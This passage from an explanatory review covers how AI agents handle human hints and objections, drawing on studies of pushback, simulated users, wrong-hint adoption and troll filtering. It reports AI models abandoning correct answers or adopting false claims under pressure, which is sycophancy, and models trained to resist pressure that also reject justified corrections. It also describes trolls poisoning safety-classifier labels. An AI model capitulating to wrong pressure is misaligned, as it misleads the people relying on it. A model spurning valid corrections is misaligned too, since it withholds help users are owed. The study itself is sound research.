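P(correct | pushback) = 0.8 × 0.193 / (0.8 × 0.193 + 0.2 × 0.238) = 0.76

The objection should lower the system's confidence by only about four points. A system that gave in to every such objection would be abandoning a correct position about three times out of four. If the user replies without objecting, confidence should rise to only 81%, so the lack of an objection is weak evidence too.

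These results depend on which model judged the challenges. Huang had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge a smaller set, and by its judgements real users pushed back against 13.8% of correct challenges and 26.6% of incorrect ones. The table shows the same calculation for both judges, and for a simulated user played by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in the same conversations.

| Who replied, and which judge | Pushback if correct | Pushback if incorrect | Confidence after pushback, from 80% |
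|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, main judge | 19.3% | 23.8% | 76% |
| Real users, second judge | 13.8% | 26.6% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna, main judge | 21.1% | 48.8% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna, second judge | 25.4% | 49.5% | 67% |

The second judge's figures for real users come from small samples, in which users objected to 11 of 80 correct challenges and 17 of 64 incorrect ones. The main judge had far more conversations, but the uncertainty ranges of its two objection rates for real users overlap. Real users may not have distinguished correct from incorrect challenges at all, or they may have done so about as well as the second judge's figures suggest. Either way, a system that was 80% sure should still be more likely right than wrong after a single objection.

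The two judges agreed only moderately about which challenges were correct (0.52 out of 1), and no human checked their judgments. Challenges labeled "incorrect" were often unwarranted objections or refusals rather than factual errors by the chatbot. The model that detected pushback found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public set of conversations. Missed cases alone wouldn't change the calculation if the model missed the same share after correct and incorrect challenges, because both pushback rates would fall by the same proportion.

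Huang also selected unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of users pushed back. Many users left without replying and may also have disagreed.

The biggest limit in applying this calculation to an agent that asks for hints is that these users objected without being asked, often about general facts on which they had no special authority. But the analyst decides what a quick pit stop means, so "no, I meant 23 seconds" should settle the question. The calculation fits better when the agent and the analyst disagree about something either could look up, such as how many stops took place in a particular race. Even then, the rates could be very different for colleagues who know the data.

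### What simulated users get wrong

Simulated users tend to show knowledge that real users lack. When the chatbot agreed with a user's claim that the main judge considered wrong, real users objected in 12.2% of cases, while GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, objected in 58.1%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole because, seen from outside, the crossing takes forever. The chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, whereas Luna explained why it was wrong. An agent tested with such a simulated user would receive corrections that a real person with the same belief would be unlikely to give.

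Huang tried two remedies. Giving Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to real people's, but did not change when it pushed back. The second remedy, which worked slightly better, was to tell Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown. This reduced the gap between how often Luna objected when the chatbot was wrong and when it was right from 41 points to 31. The instruction mostly stopped Luna from correcting the user's own claims.

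The choice of model used to simulate users also matters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back against 50% of challenges and Claude Haiku 4.5 against 13.5%, while real users in the same conversations pushed back against about 21%. An agent could therefore seem to face stubborn users in one experiment and agreeable ones in another only because different models simulated them.

Simulated users also make too few mistakes. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the people in their multiple-choice study. Without special training, it greatly overestimated how well people did with a chatbot's help because it didn't reproduce their errors. Training it on real conversations made its results track people's accuracy on each question more closely. When the chatbot was also GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match.

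Imitating particular people is harder. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compares simulated replies with what developers wrote in recorded coding sessions. The best simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to a single real reply and 44.9 over three replies in a row. *TellOnce* (2026) tests simulated corrections against 357 real ones from five AI researchers. The simulated correction expressed the same underlying preference as the real one in about 67% of cases, and in the rest an agent would have learned a different preference from the person's.

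Some developers write human reluctance into a simulated user's instructions. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, the simulated user is "lazy, passive" by default. It may correct the agent, but it is told to prefer silence or a short acknowledgement when a situation is unclear. This is probably more realistic than a user who explains everything, but telling a simulated user to be lazy doesn't by itself make it stay silent at the same rate as real people.

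Simulated replies that are too complete distort experiments on asking most directly. If each reply to a wrong plan has the same independent chance of containing the missing fact, an agent needs an average of 1.8 replies to get it from people like the Ask2Decide participants, but only 1.1 from the ordinary simulated operator. A test with that operator would therefore understate how often an agent has to ask a person again.

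The effect on the finished work was less clear. Tang and colleagues ran the same agent on 22 tasks with human and simulated operators. Its first plan was unworkable in 32.9% of sessions with people and 48.5% with the simulated operator, so people were more helpful at first. After revisions, the plan was still unworkable in 7.6% of sessions with people and 6.1% with the simulated operator. The agent could receive up to 15 messages from the operator and had three attempts at the plan, which was usually enough to make up for an incomplete reply, but in ordinary work a person might stop answering after the second question.

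Tang and colleagues' adjusted operator reproduces people's omissions but not their mistakes. It leaves out the needed fact in 48% of its replies to a wrong plan, compared with 43% for people, but only 1.1% of its answers about the notes were wrong or invented. In the tests of the four models, a further check kept its replies consistent with the notes. Experiments with such an operator can test whether an agent copes with a vague analyst, but not whether the agent would notice that "20 seconds" is wrong.

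## What the system should do with a hint that may be wrong

Suppose the agent has correctly counted pit stops under 23 seconds, and the analyst replies "use 20 seconds". If the agent obeys, it replaces a correct count with a wrong one. Wrong-hint adoption is how often a system follows a wrong hint. It depends on the model, the wording of the hint and the other evidence the model has.

### Wrong hints with and without evidence

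In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave hints to two agents that answered difficult research questions by searching about 100,000 documents. Each hint came before the search, as a tentative guess in the agent's own earlier message. Wrong hints were usually answers the same model had given from memory.

| Agent | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, correct hint | Accuracy, wrong hint | Gave the hinted wrong answer, without and with the hint |
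|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 29% | 46% | 26% | 2% and 10% |
| Nemotron | 13% | 34% | 19% | 3% and 21% |

Neither agent reached 50% accuracy, even though the correct hint stated the answer. Accuracy rose by another 18 and 15 points when correct hints came from the user, although their wording also differed. The wrong hint did little to reduce accuracy, partly because these agents got few answers right to begin with. Nemotron's rise from 13% to 19% is probably noise, since a plain rerun of Qwen3.5 changed its accuracy by 4 points.

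In a second experiment, Pagadala and colleagues took away the search tool and chose the evidence themselves. They tested each of four models on questions it had answered wrongly from memory, with a hint that repeated the wrong answer. Neutral evidence was on the topic and partial evidence came from relevant documents, but neither contained the correct answer. Complete evidence included a passage that did. The table gives the share of answers that repeated the hint, excluding responses that gave no answer.

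| Evidence | Tentative guess by the assistant | Confident statement by the assistant | User insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| Neutral | 58.6% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| Partial | 29.5% | 53.2% | 57.7% |
| Complete | 2.7% | 9.2% | 16.2% |

Counting responses without an answer, the models adopted the confident hint in 9.1% of cases with complete evidence. The first row overstates the effect of a hint, because a model may well repeat its own earlier answer without the hint. The last column is the closest to a human hint, but the user also asks the model to confirm the claim, so the figures don't isolate the effect of who is speaking.

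Nemotron accounts for most of the adoption in the bottom row. Even with the answer in view, it repeated the confident hint in 27.5% of responses and the insisting user's claim in 49.1%. The other three models did so in no more than 5% of responses. However, gpt-oss's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4% when the user insisted, more because it declined to answer than because it agreed.

An agent running on one of the better models will therefore usually still succeed after an analyst mistakenly tells it to "use 20 seconds", provided the 23-second rule is in its history. If the agent only guessed 23, it has no evidence against the analyst's number.

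### Challenges that contain no information

Many replies only express doubt. In early 2026 the trade press covered an experiment on such replies, for example in CXM's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds*. The experiment, reported in *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) from the technology company TELUS Digital, gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. Every answer, right or wrong, got the reply "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!"

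| Model | Right at first (of 200) | "Are you sure?": corrected / spoiled | "You are wrong!": corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 11 / 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 11 / 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 18 / 14 |

The headline is truer of the average than of any one model. "Are you sure?" slightly raised the scores of three of the four models and halved GPT-5.2's. Claude hardly reacted to that question but changed 93 of its 131 right answers when flatly contradicted. CXM also reports a TELUS Digital poll of 1,000 American users, in which 14% said that a challenge had changed the AI's answer, and a quarter of those thought the new answer was more accurate. The experiment is better evidence because the poll measures users' impressions.

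*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested three ways of questioning a model's answer on about 2,500 solvable maths word problems. The first was "Are you sure?", the second asked whether the model's particular answer was correct, and the third suggested a wrong answer, such as "Shouldn't it be 36?" GPT-4o kept over 99% of its right answers whatever the wording, but corrected only about 5% to 10% of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers but kept only 57% to 69% of its right ones. The wording mattered most for Mistral 7B, which kept 92% of its right answers when asked whether its particular answer was correct, and about 63% with either of the other wordings.

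The suggested answer was 36 for every problem, even where 36 was absurd, so this wrong hint is easy to reject. If an analyst wrongly suggested "20 seconds", the hint would be harder to reject because it is more plausible.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both studies. When asked "Are you sure?", it kept 98% of its right answers to the easier problems and 93% of those to the harder ones, so its collapse in the TELUS experiment came from the flat contradiction "that's wrong", which hurried reviewers also tend to write.

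These models are about a year old, but the weakness persists. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models tested abandoned a significant share of their correct answers about the climate, mostly at the first objection.

Illingworth (2026), in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*, reports that challenging the model's reasoning was productive 81.5% of the time in the ordinary Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues analysed, although "productive" doesn't mean that the final answer was right. This result is compatible with the experiment's, even though the two seem to point in opposite directions. In the experiment the challenge followed every answer, including the good ones, whereas these users had already run into trouble.

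### The balance between repairs and damage

How much asking helps therefore depends on how often the system was right beforehand. Let A be its accuracy before asking. When it is right, a share m of replies mislead it, and it adopts a misleading reply with probability d. When it is wrong, a share h of replies are correct, and it uses a correct reply with probability u (its uptake). Then

accuracy after asking = A(1 − m d) + (1 − A) h u

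The first term counts the right answers that survive the reply, and the second counts the wrong answers that the reply repairs. Asking leaves accuracy unchanged when

A = h u / (h u + m d)

and lowers it when A is higher than that.

If m = 0.2, d = 0.5, h = 0.6 and u = 0.6, for example, the replies spoil 10% of right answers and repair 36% of wrong ones. A system that is right 30% of the time then improves to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.52, while one that is right 90% of the time falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.85. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of 0.36 / 0.46, or about 0.78. People's error rates vary too much between tasks for these values to be treated as typical.

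Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the same rule for bare challenges. A challenge raises accuracy when the model's initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. In the TELUS data for "Are you sure?", that limit is 95% for Gemini 3 Pro, which started at 84.5% accuracy and improved. For GPT-5.2 the limit is 14%, far below its initial accuracy of 66.5%.

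The rates c and k can change with how much a model writes before its final answer. Lee challenged small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on their answers to multiple-choice questions and varied how much they could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which may be due to chance. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A harness that makes a model answer quickly after a hint may therefore lose most of the benefit.

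The formula doesn't count wrong hints given to a system that is already wrong, although the new error may be harder to discover. It also treats the four rates as the same for easy and hard tasks, when people probably mislead more on hard ones. And it compares asking with leaving the answer alone, so it overstates the benefit of asking for an agent that could have fixed the mistake by retrying.

### The trigger as the first guard

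A bad hint can only spoil an answer that was right, so the simplest protection is to avoid asking about right answers. With the same illustrative rates, an agent that gets 90 of 100 tasks right and asks about all of them ends with about 85 right. If a trigger instead makes it ask about only 16 tasks, eight right and eight wrong, it keeps 7.2 of those right answers and repairs 2.9 of the wrong ones. It then ends with about 92 right in total, even though the people are no more reliable and the model is just as likely to accept a bad hint.

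This trigger is not very good, since half of its questions are unnecessary. It still works because accuracy on the tasks it selects is only 50%, well below break-even.

The trigger cannot protect the system from unrequested replies, such as a user's objection to a correct count. The system needs some way to judge those replies, as well as replies to requests that turn out to be unnecessary.

### Treating the hint as a claim to check

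The harness should first record the hint as a claim instead of overwriting the answer with it. It would record that the analyst says the cut-off is 20 seconds, and that the agent's query uses 23, which came from last season's report. If the agent can't find a source for its own number, it should normally use the analyst's.

How the agent should check a hint also depends on what kind of claim it is. If the analyst decides what "quick" means and says 20, the agent should not test whether 20 is true. It can only check whether it has understood the analyst and whether the analyst may have mistyped. If the analyst says the race had 41 stops, the agent can settle the question by checking the database.

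An instruction in the prompt may not be enough to make a model check a hint. Pagadala and colleagues told models to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and compare it with the evidence, but this mostly replaced some errors with others. Over 72 responses, Nemotron adopted the hinted answer 10 times instead of 12, while its correct answers fell from 31 to 29 and its refusals to answer rose from 2 to 13. The much smaller Qwen3-4B adopted the hint once instead of nine times, but its other wrong answers rose from 3 to 26. The test used only nine questions, but it suggests that the harness should make the check a separate step with a result it can inspect, rather than rely on the model to follow the instruction.

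### Testing it against evidence or a program run

To check a factual claim, the system should search for evidence that would decide between the two answers. The harness should then fetch the decisive passage and put it next to the claim, because agents often don't open the right document even when a search returns it. When Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the agents' first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. When the decisive passage was instead placed in the agents' context, accuracy was 51 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22 points higher for Nemotron than with an unhelpful passage.

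If the claim is about a calculation or code, the agent can run it. It can apply the suggested change to a copy of the work, run the tests on both versions and compare the results. In the pit-stop task, a run can reveal an impossible cut-off, though it can't prove that 20 seconds is the right one. If the analyst types "2" and the query finds no quick stops in the whole season, the agent has good reason to ask again.

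A check takes computing time and delays the task, and an agent may not know when to stop checking. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start but searched until it reached its limit and then returned no answer. A fixed limit on the number of checks prevents endless searching, though the harness must still make sure that the agent returns an answer. A check also fails when the evidence is out of date, for example when a reviewer has changed the rule since last season's report. If a hint and a document conflict, one of them is wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which one.

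### Asking for a reason

If the agent can't find evidence, it can ask the person for some. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared bare pressure with evidence in four small models. (Sycophancy is a model's excessive tendency to agree with its user.) When a user merely suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, the models abandoned 17% to 74% of their right answers. When the message was a reference note with supporting facts, they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. When the same note was introduced with "I think", they corrected only 40% to 56%.

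A reason therefore makes a hint more effective, whether the hint is right or wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added false claims to multiple-choice questions that four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, could answer correctly. The models followed a false claim far more often when the prompt credited it to a professor, a textbook or several independent sources than when the prompt presented it only as the user's belief. False results from a lookup tool were among the most persuasive claims, and most models were nearly as easily misled when the user only reported that the tool had returned that result.

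An analyst who writes "the report gives a cut-off of 20" may sway the agent almost as much as the report would. A reason is useful because it shows the harness where to look. "Which report gives the cut-off?" is a better question than "Why do you think so?", because the agent can then open the report and read the number.

The drawback is a second interruption, which people who have just typed "no, still wrong" may not welcome. The interruption is easy to justify before the agent cancels a booking, but hard when the cut-off affects one line of a draft.

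### Asking a second person

Another person can supply an independent opinion. Suppose two analysts each give the right cut-off 80% of the time, and when wrong each picks at random among four other plausible numbers. They agree on the right number in 64% of cases and on the same wrong number in only 1%, so an answer they agree on has a 98% chance of being right (0.64 / 0.65). In the other 35% of cases they disagree, and the agent has to find a third person or go back to the documents.

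The calculation holds only if the two analysts' mistakes are independent. If both learned the rule from the same outdated report, their agreement adds no evidence. The agent can also destroy the independence by asking the second analyst, "Your colleague says 20. Is that right?" It should ask the original question again without mentioning the first reply.

Asking two people the same question takes time from both, and the agent has to wait for the slower reply. It can limit this by asking a second person only when the first reply contradicts evidence it already has. Sometimes it doesn't need a second person, because the first one corrects the mistake. *Interactive Episodic Memory with User Feedback* (2026) tested this with a model that searches long videos for a moment the user describes. After one wrong piece of feedback and three correct ones, the model did about as well as it did without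 the wrong one. Relying on later corrections works if the person keeps answering and the agent has done nothing irreversible in the meantime.

### Weighting people by their record

A system that works with the same people for months can learn whose hints tend to be right. A harness could add this record to each hint, for example that the person has been right in 18 of 20 earlier cases. The model can use the record directly, because Shapira and colleagues found that models follow a source more often when its stated accuracy is higher.

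The best evidence on finding unreliable users comes from chatbots that learn from the public. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used labels from users to train a program to recognise unsafe messages. In their main test, half of the simulated users were honest and half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

The filter divides the labelled messages into groups, trains a model on all but one group, and compares that model's predictions with the users' labels in the group left out. It repeats this for every group and counts how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions. It discards everything from users who disagree too often, then discards single labels that look wrong among the remaining users. A final model is trained on what is left.

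| What the filter removes | Error rate of the final model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
| All labels from suspicious users | 23% |
| Single suspicious labels | 19% |
| Both | 12% |
| Exactly the bad labels (not possible in practice) | 8% |

The user's record helps the system judge a label, but it should not be the only criterion. Banning users outright did worse than judging each label, since even these trolls gave the right label a fifth of the time. On 527 real messages to the chatbot BlenderBot 3, a filter that considered the user's other messages identified poor messages better than one that looked at each message alone.

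In the main test, only 54% of the labels that the best filter removed were bad, so it also discarded many good ones. When all users were honest, filtering raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. Some trolls submitted only subtle unsafe messages and marked them as safe, which Ju and colleagues call gaslighting. None of their methods did better against these trolls than using no filter, and the best one raised the error rate from 21% to 28%.

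The method is also weak for an agent that asks for hints because it measures people by their agreement with a model trained mostly on other people's answers. If only one analyst knows about this season's rule change, that analyst will disagree with everyone, including the agent, and will look like a troll just when the knowledge is most valuable. An analyst's record should therefore come from cases that someone later settled by other means, such as a final audited count. Such cases are scarce, and a small sample leaves the error rate uncertain. If an analyst has been wrong in 2 of 10 settled cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anything from about 6% to 51%.

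### Inferring the truth from several raters

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) showed that a system can sometimes estimate people's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. Several users label each message as safe or unsafe, and a statistical method called latent class analysis assumes that the messages fall into two hidden groups. It estimates how likely each user is to label a message "safe" in each group, and how likely each message is to belong to each group. It adjusts these two sets of estimates in turn until they fit the observed labels.

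In Ilagan's example, 70% of messages belong to group A. One user calls 91% of group A safe and 14% of group B. Another user does roughly the opposite, with 35% and 73%. Suppose the first user labels a new message safe and the second labels it unsafe. A majority vote is tied. The model instead compares

- group A: 0.7 × 0.91 × 0.65 = 0.414
- group B: 0.3 × 0.14 × 0.27 = 0.011

and puts the message in group A with a probability of 97%. The second user's label counts as evidence for the opposite of what it says, so the method has no need to remove that user.

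In simulations with 50 users and five labels per message, the method recovered the right labels very accurately even when 90% of the users were trolls, provided that they lied consistently. A majority vote fails in that case. When the trolls answered at random, the method had no pattern to use and sometimes did worse than a vote. It also can't determine which group is safe. Ilagan assumed that most messages are safe, which in effect means trusting the chatbot instead of the users.

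Each user had to label about 20 messages, roughly five times as many as the filter by Ju and colleagues would have needed. An office would not have five analysts answer every question about pit stops. The method suits a service that asks many people the same few questions, because it collects many answers to each one anyway.

### When a system doubts too much

One objection to all these guards is that a system trained or instructed to doubt its users will also ignore them when they are right. The formula shows how much harm this can do. With the earlier illustrative values, a guard that cuts the adoption of misleading replies from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves uptake unchanged raises the result for the system that is right 90% of the time from 85% to 92%. If the guard also halves uptake, that system gets 90%, the same as before asking. The system that is right 30% of the time, which benefits most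 from asking, then reaches only 42%, compared with 52% without any guard.

Shapira and colleagues found this coupling in current model families. They gave models a mix of questions, attaching a wrong suggestion to those the models had answered correctly and a right one to those they had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a trustworthy source made the same suggestion, Opus adopted it in 27% and Sonnet in 98%. Opus passed up many justified corrections, so its 21% alone doesn't show that it is the safer model. Prompts that told a model to resist its user also made it resist reliable sources, even though the prompts didn't mention such sources.

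Training a model to resist wrong hints can also make it reject correct ones. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, it gave in less often, by 33 percentage points, but its rate of justified corrections fell by 49 to 54 points. Training it both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones reduced yielding on that set by 26 points and slightly increased justified corrections. However, for every model they tested, the two abilities failed to improve together on at least one of four question sets.

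The objection is strongest against guards that make the model less likely to change its answer at all. Part of the coupling may also come from the way researchers measure it. Shapira and colleagues had the models return only the letter of an answer, so the models could not weigh the claim in writing. Lee found signs that, in small models, a single tendency to change the answer governs both good and bad changes when replies are short, but that the two vary separately when the model can finish its reasoning. Whether this holds for large models is unknown. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tries to separate good and bad changes inside the model by reducing the influence of words that only apply pressure and increasing the influence of words that carry information.

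A harness can avoid much of the problem by checking the hint but leaving the decision to the person. In the pit-stop task, it would compare the hint with the documents and, if they conflict, show the analyst both: "Last season's report gives 23 seconds. Should I use 20 instead?" An analyst who mistyped or misremembered can then see the mistake, and one who has changed the rule only needs to type "yes".
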